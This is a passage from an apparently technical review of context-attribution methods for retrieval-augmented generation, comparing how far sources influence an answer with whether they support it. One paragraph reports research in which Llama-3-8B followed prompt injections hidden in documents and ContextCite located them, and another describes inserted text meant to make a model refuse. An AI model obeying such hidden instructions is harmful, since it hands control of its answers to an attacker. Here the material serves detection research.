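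Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models, using nearly the same measure as a leave-one-out score, but averaged over tokens. Adding "Paris is part of France" to the prompt made that sentence a more probable reply when the model was asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect weakened as models got bigger, in families that went up to 72 billion parameters. Plain repetition may therefore contribute less to scores for the largest current models. But the context's effect on replies that did not appear in it grew with model size, so bigger models are not simply less sensitive to irrelevant text.

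A passage that does not support the answer can score high when the model copies part of a sentence from it into a different claim. For example, a model that writes "Tokyo is part of France" can take the word "France" from "Paris is part of France", which does not support the claim about Tokyo. When the model instead repeats a whole sentence word for word, the source does support it, and crediting the source is correct.

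Some copying is more selective. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes a small number of heads, present in all four model families tested, that find the information a question asks for and copy its tokens into the output. Attribution scores that arise from this kind of copying should track support better. However, researchers usually identify these heads by the share of the answer's tokens they copy, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that this can miss heads involved in paraphrase or in reasoning over the context. Research on copying may therefore overstate how much models rely on it.

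Li and colleagues tried to cover paraphrase too when they looked for the parts of a model responsible for ARC-JSD's scores. They removed the top-ranked sentence from the context and measured how much the output of each attention head and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer changed. MLP layers process each token's representation separately, and researchers associate them with stored knowledge. To make the outputs comparable, Li and colleagues converted them into next-token probabilities with a technique called the logit lens, then computed the JSD between the probabilities with and without the sentence.

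The attention heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, and the MLP layers that changed most were in the middle and higher layers. When Li and colleagues masked the top ten heads, the model's output moved by 2.23 on their JSD scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, though the random results varied widely. In Qwen2-1.5B, switching off a higher-scoring component also reduced attribution accuracy more.

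This shows where the influence occurs but not what kind it is. Removing the sentence would change both a head that copies a name and a head that helps work out who founded what. Li and colleagues cross-checked their results by measuring whether a component moves the prediction closer to the token in the answer. But this measure also uses the token the model wrote, whether or not the sentence supports it.

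Their mosquito example shows that a sentence can influence an answer without being copied word for word. The top-ranked sentence has "a pair of wings" where the answer has "two wings", so the score reflected shared meaning, and the sentence does support the answer. A sentence can also influence an answer it doesn't support. Niu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top choices were "love" and "football". When they put "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, the top choice became "Spanish". A leave-one-out score would attribute "Spanish" to the sentence about Russia, which doesn't contain the word or support the claim that people in Argentina speak Spanish.

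### Why names outweigh the rest of the sentence

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a word whose probability is *p* without a passage can add at most −ln *p* to that passage's score. This limit is 6.21 for "Mary", where *p* is 0.002, and 0.03 for "founded", where *p* is 0.97. Rare names, unusual numbers and technical terms have high limits because a model is unlikely to predict them without the passage, while the words that connect them often have low limits.

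Some of those connecting words decide whether the sentence is true. Suppose the answer is "Mary Okafor founded the observatory before the war", and without any passage the model gives "before" and "after" a probability of 0.5 each. A passage that shows which word is right by dating the founding can score at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for that word, while a passage that supplies the name of a visiting lecturer can score over 8. Scores are similarly limited for "not", "only" or "increased" when there are only two or three plausible choices.

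Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, as Liu and Chu do, wouldn't help, because every passage's score for a given statement would shrink by the same factor. The number of tokens in a name doesn't affect a leave-one-out score, since the log-probabilities of the pieces add up to the log-probability of the whole. It can affect ARC-JSD, which limits each token to 1 bit. The limit stops any single token from dominating the score, but a name split into several tokens can contribute several bits. In the shipbuilding example, the founders' names that stood out were Amos and Wilfrid Ayre, which the model wrote partly as the tokens "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re".

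Attribution methods also keep the earlier words of the answer fixed when they remove a passage. The lecture passage's score of 2.94 for "Okafor" therefore measures how much the passage helps to continue "It was founded by Mary". The calculation never compares "Okafor founded it" with "Okafor did something else there". A different word order would introduce that comparison. If the answer were "Mary Okafor founded it", the lecture passage might make "lectured" a competitor to "founded" and lower the probability of "founded" from 0.97 to, say, 0.80. That would reduce the passage's score by 0.19, which is small compared with what the name adds.

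Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which ContextCite scores single words. They asked Llama-3-8B how many points the teams scored in the third quarter of an American football game, and it answered that the third quarter was scoreless. The highest score, 14.1, went to a word in the phrase "After a scoreless third quarter", which supports the answer. The next highest, 7.09, went to a word in "After a scoreless first quarter", which doesn't. No other word in the report of the game scored above 1.6. The first-quarter phrase probably scored high because it shares the words "scoreless" and "quarter" with the answer.

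When the sources are whole sentences, a sentence that mainly identifies a person can score higher than the one that supports the claim. Llama-3-8B answered the question about King Crimson and the 2011 solo album with "Steven Wilson". The sentence that lists King Crimson among the artists he has worked with scored 1.46, while a sentence giving his full name, date of birth and musical genre scored 1.71. The biographical sentence tells the reader who "He" is at the start of the King Crimson sentence, but on its own it supports neither half of the answer. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the King Crimson sentence came second with 5.17, and the biographical sentence wasn't among the top four, so this ranking depended on the model as well as the text.

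### Negated and misread passages

A passage that denies the answer can still score high if the model misreads it, as with the report of a false rumour in the coup example. False statements in the prompt can also have an especially strong influence. Niu and colleagues compared "Japan is in Asia" with "Japan is in Africa" as text before the question about Greece. The false version raised "Africa" more than the true version raised "Asia", and the same pattern held across their other facts. They didn't test negated statements, so this doesn't show how models treat a "not". But it suggests that a passage that conflicts with what a model has learned can influence its words more than one that agrees.

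Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen2-7B contradicted the correct answer even though the context credited with its response contained that answer. They reported a rate of 13.4% on HotpotQA questions. They then damped the five heads and MLP layers that ARC-JSD ranked highest, whenever these pushed the prediction away from the token in the answer, and the rate fell to 8.2%. Damping five random ones left it at 12.7%. Each such contradiction is worse for a reader than the Larkhill case, because the credited text shows that the answer is wrong. But Li and colleagues describe the sample as 200 questions on which the model had been untruthful, so 13.4% can't be the rate for ordinary questions.

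Passages that the model misreads aren't always cited. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a document explains that entering a code stops the siren after someone accidentally sets off a security alarm. The model, Zephyr 7B, wrote that entering the code *prevents* false alarms. MIRAGE cited nothing for this sentence, despite the words it shared with the document. Another run produced the correct statement that a person can cancel the alarm by giving a password at the keypad, and MIRAGE cited the document for it.

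MIRAGE leaves a sentence without a citation only if none of its tokens counts as context-sensitive. If a mistaken sentence has no citation, the documents therefore had relatively little effect on its words, and the model may have written it largely from memory. A misread passage will score high if it changed the token probabilities, but if the model made the mistake by itself, a passage on the same subject may get no credit.

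### When one token earns a citation

The causes described so far would affect even a perfectly accurate measurement of influence. MIRAGE has two more, one of which is that its gradient lengths have no sign. Suppose the Larkhill prompt held a second passage, which named Peter Lindqvist as the founder. That passage would make "Mary" less probable, so its leave-one-out score would be negative. Under MIRAGE, the word "Peter" could get a high score because the prediction is sensitive to it, and the answer "It was founded by Mary Okafor" would then cite a passage that contradicts it. ARC-JSD has the same weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a signed gradient, which seems the natural remedy, but their version (the gradient multiplied by the token's own representation) was worse than the unsigned length at finding influential sources.

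The other cause is that a single selected context token is enough to cite its document. If MIRAGE keeps the top three context tokens, every context-sensitive token in the answer leads to at least one citation, however small the gradients are. Keeping the top 5% can select even more tokens. With five documents of 100 tokens each, it selects 25 context tokens for every context-sensitive token in the answer.

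Qi and colleagues plotted the scores for one such case, in which Zephyr 7B had written the token "9" in a long answer. Only a handful of tokens in the retrieved documents contributed to the "9", and the rest scored low. The top 5% was enough to identify the document that directly mentioned the number. They take this as a reason why the exact threshold matters little. The result is also reassuring about influence, because the high scores pointed to where the model most likely got the number.

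Whether a document supports a "9" in the answer depends on what the number refers to. If the document gives 9 hours as a battery's life and the answer gives 9 hours as its charging time, the document doesn't support the answer. It still contains the token "9", though, and MIRAGE could cite it for the whole sentence. The scores have one tall spike at the "9" whether or not the two numbers refer to the same thing.

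### Is the credit simply correct?

Someone who takes attribution to mean influence can reply that the score in the Larkhill example is correct. The passage did cause the model to write "Mary Okafor", and the score measures that effect. Whether the passage also proves the claim is, on this view, a separate question. This reading partly fits ordinary usage. Wallat and colleagues, who require support as well as influence, note that Merriam-Webster defines "attribute" as explaining something by indicating a cause.

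For some purposes, a passage that doesn't support the answer should score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite can expose prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. With one kind of injection, Llama-3-8B followed the hidden instruction in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked that instruction first in 90 of them. This is the right ranking for a method that looks for causes, though a method that looked for support would miss the instruction because it doesn't support anything.

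Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a stranger case by accident. They had inserted text into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, a place in New York State, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the inserted text. The model turned out to refuse even without that text. No passage can entail a refusal, so the top-ranked sentence did not support the output, but it plausibly caused it.

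If this reply is right and the lecture passage's high score is correct, then a high score is not evidence that a passage supports the answer. A system that prints the top-ranked passage as a citation therefore needs other evidence that the passage supports the answer. The lecture passage did influence the sentence, but only by supplying the name. The word "founded" came from the question, and the model joined the two. The claim that Okafor founded the observatory has no source anywhere in the prompt.

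The defence also applies only to scores that measure how much a passage actually made the answer more likely. MIRAGE can cite a document because the prediction was sensitive to a rival name, or because one of the document's tokens fell just inside the top 5%, and those citations may not accurately report influence either.

### Which words get the credit, and how often does it mislead?

If names and numbers usually get most of the credit, the Larkhill problem should be widespread. The closest study of token types is *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which aims to detect answers that are inconsistent with the retrieved text. *TPA* splits the probability of each token in an answer into seven parts, including those attributed to the retrieved text, the question, the earlier words of the answer and the layers associated with stored knowledge. It then averages each part separately for nouns,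 verbs, numerals and so on, and trains a classifier on the averages.

For Llama-2 and Mistral models, one of the most useful signals was how much the retrieved text contributed to nouns. In Llama-2-7B, a small contribution made it more likely that the answer was inconsistent with the text. This counts in favour of the scores, because nouns that come from the passages tend to appear in answers that the passages support. The lecture passage is an exception, and a detector that relied on nouns would probably miss it. For Llama-3-8B, the leading signal was the contribution to adpositions, such as "by", "in" and "before". These words express how things relate to one another, and the name in the Larkhill answer leaves that out.

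When Lu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer instead of averaging each word class separately, the classifier did worse in all seven combinations of model and dataset. Separate averages improved the F1 score by 1.8 to 4.6% on the larger dataset, RAGTruth, and by 22.5% in one case on a much smaller dataset. The F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that get flagged. A single total for a whole sentence therefore discards information about whether the sentence is sound. Attribution methods report this kind of total for each source, but Lu and colleagues divide up the credit partly by attention weights and not by removing passages, so their figures don't carry over directly.

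*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that passages like the one about Okafor's lectures will often be in the prompt. The study examined which words lead a retriever to choose a document. Nouns and proper nouns made up more than 70% of the most influential words for one retriever and around 50% for another, and both retrievers relied heavily on words that the question and the document share. A search for the founder of the Larkhill Observatory will therefore retrieve pages that mention the observatory, whether or not they discuss its founding.

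Randl and colleagues also computed Shapley values for each document's effect on each token of the answer, and summed them over the tokens. A few documents had high totals and the rest were near zero. Scores like these are good at separating the documents a model used from those it didn't use, but they leave little room to distinguish a document that states the answer from one that only supplies its key word. In 15% to 83% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset, the document with the highest total was one the retriever had ranked outside its top three. A document ranked that low may still support the answer, so these percentages don't measure how often an unsupportive document scored highest.

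None of these studies measures how often the top-ranked source fails to support the statement, or what share of a typical score comes from names and numbers. Lu and colleagues show which word classes help a classifier, not which classes receive the most credit, and the word-by-word scores from ContextCite, ARC-JSD and MIRAGE are single examples. Measuring the failure rate would require scoring the sources for a large sample of ordinary answers and having people judge whether each top-ranked source entails its statement. Breaking the scores down by word class would then show whether most failures resemble the Larkhill case, where the passage contains the name but not the claim.

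## Why can a passage that supports the answer score low?

Suppose someone asks a RAG system who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the system answers "George Eliot". One passage in the prompt states that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, so it plainly supports the answer. But the novel is famous, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.85 without the passage and 0.90 with it (invented numbers, as in the other worked examples in this section). The leave-one-out score is

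$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.85} \approx 0.06.$$

The passage about Mary Okafor's lectures, which did not support the claim that she founded the observatory, scored 8.65.

No passage could have scored more than −ln 0.85, or about 0.16, for this answer. ContextCite uses logits, which have no such ceiling, but the *Middlemarch* passage would still raise the answer's logit by only 0.46. The lecture passage raised the logit of Okafor's name by 9.5.

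Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this and call it potentially unintuitive, but they want context attribution to credit none of the context when a model writes a statement from what it learned in pretraining. By that standard, a score near zero is correct for the *Middlemarch* passage, and a reader who wants to check who wrote the novel needs another way to find the passage.

However, a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the passage. In the date-editing experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it could have produced the original value from memory.

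Abbas and colleagues also tested how well removal-based scores separate answers that came from the passages from answers that came from memory. They used AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Leave-one-out scores achieved 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, achieved 0.51. They argue that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible value at once, whereas editing it forces the model to choose between two values. After a removal, the model can fall back on its memory or another passage, so the probability hardly changes, whichever source it had relied on before.

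Abbas and colleagues got better results, with an average AUROC of 0.79, when they compared the model's probabilities with and without the entire context at the token where the disputed value appears. But for Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when they looked only at values the model had already learned. They conclude that the comparison measures what a model had already learned rather than what it used.

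Earlier words in the answer can mask a passage in much the same way. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context gives a person's year of birth, and a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it keeps the first in place, so the model can still work out the age without the passage. The passage may then get no credit for the age, although the age depends on it.

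### Two passages with the same fact

A passage can also score low when the model has no information about the subject from training. For example, a prompt about the Larkhill Observatory might contain two passages that both name Mary Okafor as its founder.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Removing one passage lowers the answer's log-probability by ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02. Removing both lowers it by ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.81. The answer depends almost entirely on the two passages, but their leave-one-out scores add up to about 1% of the drop from removing both. A third passage that made the name slightly more likely for some other reason could rank above them.

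Retrieval makes this situation likely because, as Randl and colleagues note, documents that match the same query tend to overlap. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact recurs within long documents such as reports and financial filings in *One Fact, Many Places*. In one report, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" (92%) appears in both a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in both on page 34. Of 154 sampled questions about such documents, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the location the benchmark lists as the evidence. Human reviewers found some copies that the first search had missed, which suggests a true rate of 30 to 33%.

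Yuan and colleagues then gave models six pages at a time and masked parts of them with grey boxes. For facts with a copy in the input, 41 to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they masked only the listed location but did not when they masked every known copy. The four models included GPT-6.1 Sol, at 41%, so the effect isn't confined to small models. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. Because they selected facts that had copies, the percentages don't show how often users will meet the problem.

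They also ran ContextCite on the text of the same pages with a 4-billion-parameter model. When a fact had no copy, the best rank of its text block averaged 2.7. When a fact did have a copy, the listed block's rank averaged 13.0 and its score was about a third as high. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as that of a single block without copies, so ContextCite had split the score among them. The rankings changed a lot between 64 and 128 removals, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single question.

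Masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it. But Yuan and colleagues point out that if regions A and B both contain the fact, masking A, B or both can't show which one the model used. This hardly matters to a reader who wants support, since either region supports the answer.

### Sharing credit between copies

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by considering what a passage adds to every smaller set of passages as well as to the full set. If *D* is the set of *n* retrieved passages and *v*(*S*) is the log-probability of the answer with only the passages in *S*, then passage *j* gets

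$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two passages, this is the average of two numbers. Adding a Larkhill passage to an empty context raises the log-probability by ln(0.88/0.02), or 3.78. Adding it when the other passage is already there raises the log-probability by 0.02. Each passage therefore gets about 1.90, and the two values add up to the 3.81 that the passages contribute together. This property, called efficiency, always holds.

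ContextCite also averages over subsets. If all four combinations of the two passages occurred equally often, it would give each passage a weight of about 3.04 on its logit scale. But a linear formula can't represent the fact that the second passage adds almost nothing once the first is included. With these weights, it predicts a probability of 0.64 for one passage alone, while the true probability is 0.88.

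Extra copies also dilute ContextCite's scores faster than they dilute Shapley values. Suppose there are five copies and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. A copy changes the result only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16 if a fair coin toss decides whether to include each copy. Each copy therefore gets about a sixteenth of the total effect from ContextCite and a fifth from the Shapley value. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide revenue among the creators of documents, treats this dilution as an advantage because it rewards unique content.

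In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the averaging helps. For each of 100 questions with ten documents, they tried every combination to find the two to five documents whose joint removal hurt the answer most. Shapley values picked out 70 to 80% of these documents, depending on the model and the number removed, compared with 52 to 62% for leave-one-out scores. Exact Shapley values for ten documents require 1,024 combinations, but ContextCite did about as well with 100.

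Averaging over subsets does not solve the problem with *Middlemarch*, because the model's weights already contain the answer and are the same for every combination of passages. By efficiency, the values of all the passages must add up to the difference between the answer's log-probability with every passage and with none. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the values add up to only about 0.06, however many passages name George Eliot.

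The repair has limits even for redundancy. Nematov and colleagues asked models about fictional places and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. In one case, two documents described the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. The first document always scored higher, and swapping the order swapped the scores. The answer's wording also followed the first document, which may explain the scores. Mistral-7B wrote that people greet each other by "touching elbows" when the document containing that phrase came first, and wrote "the elbow-touch greeting", the other document's phrase, when the order was reversed. The higher score may thus accurately measure influence on the wording, even though the two documents support the answer equally well.

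Nematov and colleagues also warn that a reader can't tell from the documents' values alone whether they are duplicates or each supply a different half of the answer. Suppose two complementary documents give the answer a probability of 0.90 together, 0.134 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. Each adds 1.90 to the answer's log-probability whether or not the other is present, so each has a Shapley value of 1.90, the same as each Larkhill copy. But a reader needs both complementary documents and only one of the copies. Leave-one-out scores help here because they would be 1.90 for each complementary document and 0.02 for each copy.

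Their last case resembles the question about the coup in Kinshasa. Someone asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and another gives her salary. Every method they tested scored the salary document far higher, whichever document came first, and the same pattern appeared on average across their other two-step questions. The salary document contains both her name and the figure, so a model could guess the answer from it alone, but it doesn't establish that she is the most popular actor.

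Some researchers think duplicates should score low. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each part of the context by the information it provides about the output that the rest of the context doesn't, so exact duplicates both get zero. The researchers argue that crediting every repetition creates a false impression that several independent sources agreed. That worry is reasonable, especially if an attacker has planted the repeated text. But in their example, someone gets the same directions to a café from two people, and they want the first person to get the credit and the second to get none. Their formula gives neither person credit, and scoring duplicate passages this way would leave a reader with no passage to open. Whether a duplicate's low score is an error depends on whether the score is meant to measure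 unique information or support.

### Teaching a model what the passages contain

The *Middlemarch* problem is hard to study because nobody outside the companies that train the models knows exactly what was in the training data. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) got round this by fine-tuning three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They could then compare the scores for the same passages before and after a model had learned their contents.

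The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question comes with six segments of text, three from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from a separate collection that the models never saw during fine-tuning. For each kind, a search retrieved ten candidates and GPT-4o chose the three most relevant. GPT-4o then joined the six shuffled segments into one continuous document, with markers showing where each came from.

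The fine-tuning worked. Without any context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM. TracLLM repeatedly splits a long context in half and keeps the most promising parts. It scores each part both by removing it from the full context and by adding it to an empty one. They introduced four metrics to judge the methods.

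| Metric | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score (BCS) | Whether the top-ranked segments are sufficient and necessary for correct answers before fine-tuning | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) | Whether the ranking of segments stays the same after fine-tuning | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Attribution preservation score (APS) | The harmonic mean of BCS and CAC | 0.20 to 0.48 |
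| Source separation precision (SSP) | How often the scores reveal whether the fine-tuning texts contained a segment | At best 0.52 |

BCS combines two fractions. Let *a* be the model's accuracy with the full context, with no context, with only the top *k* segments, or with everything except those segments. Then

$$\text{Util} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{Util} \cdot \text{RmI}}.$$

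For Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the full context's benefit on its own, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 7%, giving a BCS of 0.20. This is consistent with the other segments containing much of the same information, so a low BCS can reflect either redundancy in the context or a bad ranking.

CAC compares the two rankings by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to agreement at the top and is 1 for identical rankings. The results range from 0.34 to 0.56, but by the standard formula two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.33 on average. The lowest results, from TracLLM and AttriBoT on Qwen3-8B, are barely above chance.

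After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also shifted lower, as we would expect from the *Middlemarch* example, since all three methods use the probability of the response. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. It compares the model's internal representations of tokens, so it depends less directly on that probability.

Trinh and colleagues regard low consistency as a failure because a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its contents. This reasoning holds for support, but a fine-tuned model depends less on text it has learned, so an accurate measure of influence should change. Their result is therefore good evidence that the scores don't measure support, but it doesn't show that they measure influence badly. Fine-tuning on unrelated texts might also change the rankings somewhat, and comparing the results with those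 from a model fine-tuned that way would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

For SSP, Trinh and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered incorrectly without context before fine-tuning and correctly after it. They then used each method's scores to label segments as knowledge from the context or from the weights. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment was labeled as context knowledge if it had at least an equal share of the total score, and as knowledge from the weights otherwise. The rules for ContextCite and TracLLM also depended on how well the model could produce the response without context. Since half the segments came from the fine-tuning texts, guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B.

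This test is harsh because the model can answer all these questions without any of the six segments, so removing a segment from either collection may change very little. A segment from the unseen collection may also score low because it doesn't help with the question, and the conversion rule would then wrongly assign it to the weights. Still, users face the same ambiguity, since they can't tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant or the model already knows what is in it.

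### Why the usual tests don't reveal the problem

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles with the same three models, and its LDS was 0.90 to 0.97. So a method can predict the effects of removals almost perfectly and still give a low score to a passage that states the answer.

For example, the *Middlemarch* passage's score of 0.06 predicts that removing the passage will lower the log-probability by 0.06, and it does. The top-*k* drop and the LDS both compare scores with the results of removals, so this score is correct by both measures.

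Removal tests can expose some failures caused by redundancy. If leave-one-out ranks the two Larkhill copies below other passages, its top-2 drop will be small, and a method that ranks the copies first will have a larger drop of 3.81. The same comparison isn't possible for parametric knowledge, because removing passages from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned about George Eliot in training.

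Trinh and colleagues avoid this circularity by using correct answers as the standard, but correctness isn't the same as influence or support. A segment can influence the wording of a response without changing which option the model picks, and so without affecting accuracy. A segment can also help a model eliminate three wrong options without entailing the right one. Their metrics show whether the top-ranked segments help the model pass a test, but a reader checking a statement would still have to read those segments.

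Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pretraining. A model that has just been fine-tuned on a small collection of texts may store their contents differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in web training data. Trinh and colleagues recommend trying other fine-tuning methods and settings. They also say the questions and answers used for SSP came from the training data. If fine-tuning included those questions, the models may have learned some answers directly instead of learning the facts in the passages.

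Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, separate the two sources of knowledge without fine-tuning. They test what a model knows and then build pairs of examples in which the model can draw on only the context or only its stored knowledge. This shows where each answer came from, but it leaves out cases like *Middlemarch*, where the model has both.

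## How closely do the scores agree with judgements of support?

Single examples show that influence and support can differ, but not how often. In 2024, Qi and colleagues introduced MIRAGE and made an early attempt to compare the two on a larger scale.

They took human judgements of support from XOR-AttriQA, a dataset introduced in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023). It contains questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A system called CORA answered them from Wikipedia passages, on average five to ten per question depending on the language. The answers are short, typically a name, a number, or yes or no. For each passage, three raters decided whether the answer was attributable to it, using Rashkin and colleagues' definition, and the majority view became the label. The labels therefore record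 whether a passage supports the answer, not whether it influenced CORA.

MIRAGE needs the internal computations of the model that wrote the answer, and these depend on the order of the passages in the prompt, which the dataset doesn't record. Qi and colleagues therefore shuffled the passages until CORA reproduced its original answer, up to a limit of 200 shuffles. They recovered the answer for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples and 142 of the 500 calibration examples. They then counted how often MIRAGE's citation decisions matched the raters' labels.

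| Method | Average agreement | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 3 tokens | 79.0% | 75.2% (Telugu) | 83.8% (Japanese) |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated, top 5% of tokens | 83.4% | 80.1% (Finnish) | 89.2% (Japanese) |
| MIRAGE, calibrated, top 5% of tokens | 86.7% | 83.0% (Finnish) | 91.4% (Japanese) |
| Entailment checker with machine translation | 84.2% | 81.7% (Russian) | 90.5% (Japanese) |

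The entailment checker, TRUE, is an English model with 11 billion parameters, so Qi and colleagues translated the questions and passages for it. For the calibrated result, they set MIRAGE's threshold for context-sensitive tokens to the value that agreed best with the raters on the 142 calibration examples. The 86.7% therefore comes from a method already fitted to judgements of support, so the uncalibrated 83.4% is a better measure of how far influence alone agrees with those judgements.

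People don't agree perfectly either. Individual raters matched the majority view on 86 to 92% of examples, depending on the language. When Muller and colleagues had English speakers judge translated versions of the same examples, they disagreed with the original raters on 4 to 11% of them. In one case, CORA answered "50" to a question about how many countries there are in the United States. English speakers, but not Telugu speakers, accepted a passage that mentions 50 states as support.

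MIRAGE thus agrees with judgements of support almost as closely as a single human rater does. But its disagreements could be concentrated in cases where a passage influenced the answer without supporting it, whereas a human rater's may be spread across many kinds of borderline cases.

### Why high agreement is easy to get here

An agreement of 83% means little unless we know what share of the labels are positive. If raters had found support in only 10% of the passages, a method that never cited anything would agree with them 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues do not report this share, but the results of a very simple rule limit what it could be.

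The rule, which Muller and colleagues used as a baseline, predicts support if the text of the answer appears in the passage. For yes-or-no answers, it always predicts no support. Because the rule has only two possible outputs, its AUROC is the average of the share of supporting passages it accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. In Japanese, the AUROC was 0.773 and the accuracy was 90.4%, which is possible only if at most 21% of the Japanese labels are positive. The same calculation gives limits of 30% for Bengali, 31% for Russian and 33% for Finnish. The limit for Telugu is looser, but only 31.7% of the Telugu answers had any supporting passage.

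A method that never cited anything would therefore agree with the raters at least about two-thirds of the time in every language. In Japanese, where MIRAGE did best, such a method would agree at least 79% of the time. These minimums are for the whole dataset and may differ somewhat among the 1,144 examples for which CORA repeated its answer.

The string-matching rule's accuracy averaged 87.8%, ranging from 85.6% in Finnish to 90.4% in Japanese. Qi and colleagues also ran a simplified version of MIRAGE on the full test set. They gave CORA one passage at a time, made it reproduce the annotated answer, and checked whether the passage affected any of the answer's tokens enough to count. Agreement averaged 86.9% with calibration and 82.7% without. They compared these results with those of the trained checkers that Muller and colleagues had tested, the best of which reached 94.1%. They did not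 compare them with the string-matching rule. So searching for the answer's text in the passage predicts the raters' labels about as well as calibrated MIRAGE does.

That is what one would expect if, for most of the questions, only one passage contains the answer. The passage that supports the answer is then also the only one the model could have copied it from, and the only one that shares its key word. Influence, word overlap and support all pick out the same passage, so a method that detects any one of them gets a high score.

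The informative cases are those where a passage contains the answer but doesn't support it, or supports it in different words. String matching gets all of these wrong, and on average they make up about 12% of the labelled examples. MIRAGE's average of 86.9% doesn't show how well it handles them. It could score about 87% by being right on 99% of the examples that string matching gets right and none of the rest, or by being right on 90% of those examples and 65% of the rest. Only the latter would suggest that MIRAGE can detect support when the answer's words are a poor guide to it.

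One of the hard cases closely resembles the invented passage about Mary Okafor's lectures. The question asks for the mother tongue of the Marma people, and CORA answered "Burmese", which matches the reference answer. The passage in this case describes the Burmese language, its history and its place in the Tibeto-Burman family, but doesn't connect it with the Marma. It therefore doesn't support the answer, although a model could easily have taken the word from it.

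Among CORA's answers that matched the reference exactly, the share with no supporting passage ranged from 7% in Telugu to 47% in Japanese. Some were probably lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but Muller and colleagues found that in most cases the passages held relevant but incomplete information. A high average therefore doesn't show whether the method detects when a plausible passage fails to support the answer, which is what a reader most needs to know.

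The date-editing experiment by Abbas and colleagues did create cases in which two measures should disagree. Its labels record where a value came from, so it tests the reverse question of whether support predicts influence. Averaged over the six models, an entailment checker had an AUROC of 0.514, which is no better than guessing and lower than the AUROC of leave-one-out scores. This result is hard to interpret because the checker often failed to reject answers from memory, even though they contradicted the edited passages.

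### Longer answers

The ELI5 dataset contains questions about how or why something happens, which take several sentences to answer well. Qi and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and LLaMA 2, five web documents per question and asked them to write answers with citations. They then deleted the citations and had MIRAGE attribute the same sentences, so the two sets of citations can be compared fairly.

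ELI5 has no human labels, so TRUE supplied the judgements of support. Recall is the share of sentences that follow from their cited documents taken together. Precision is lower when a sentence has citations it doesn't need. F1 combines recall and precision.

| Model | Citations from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
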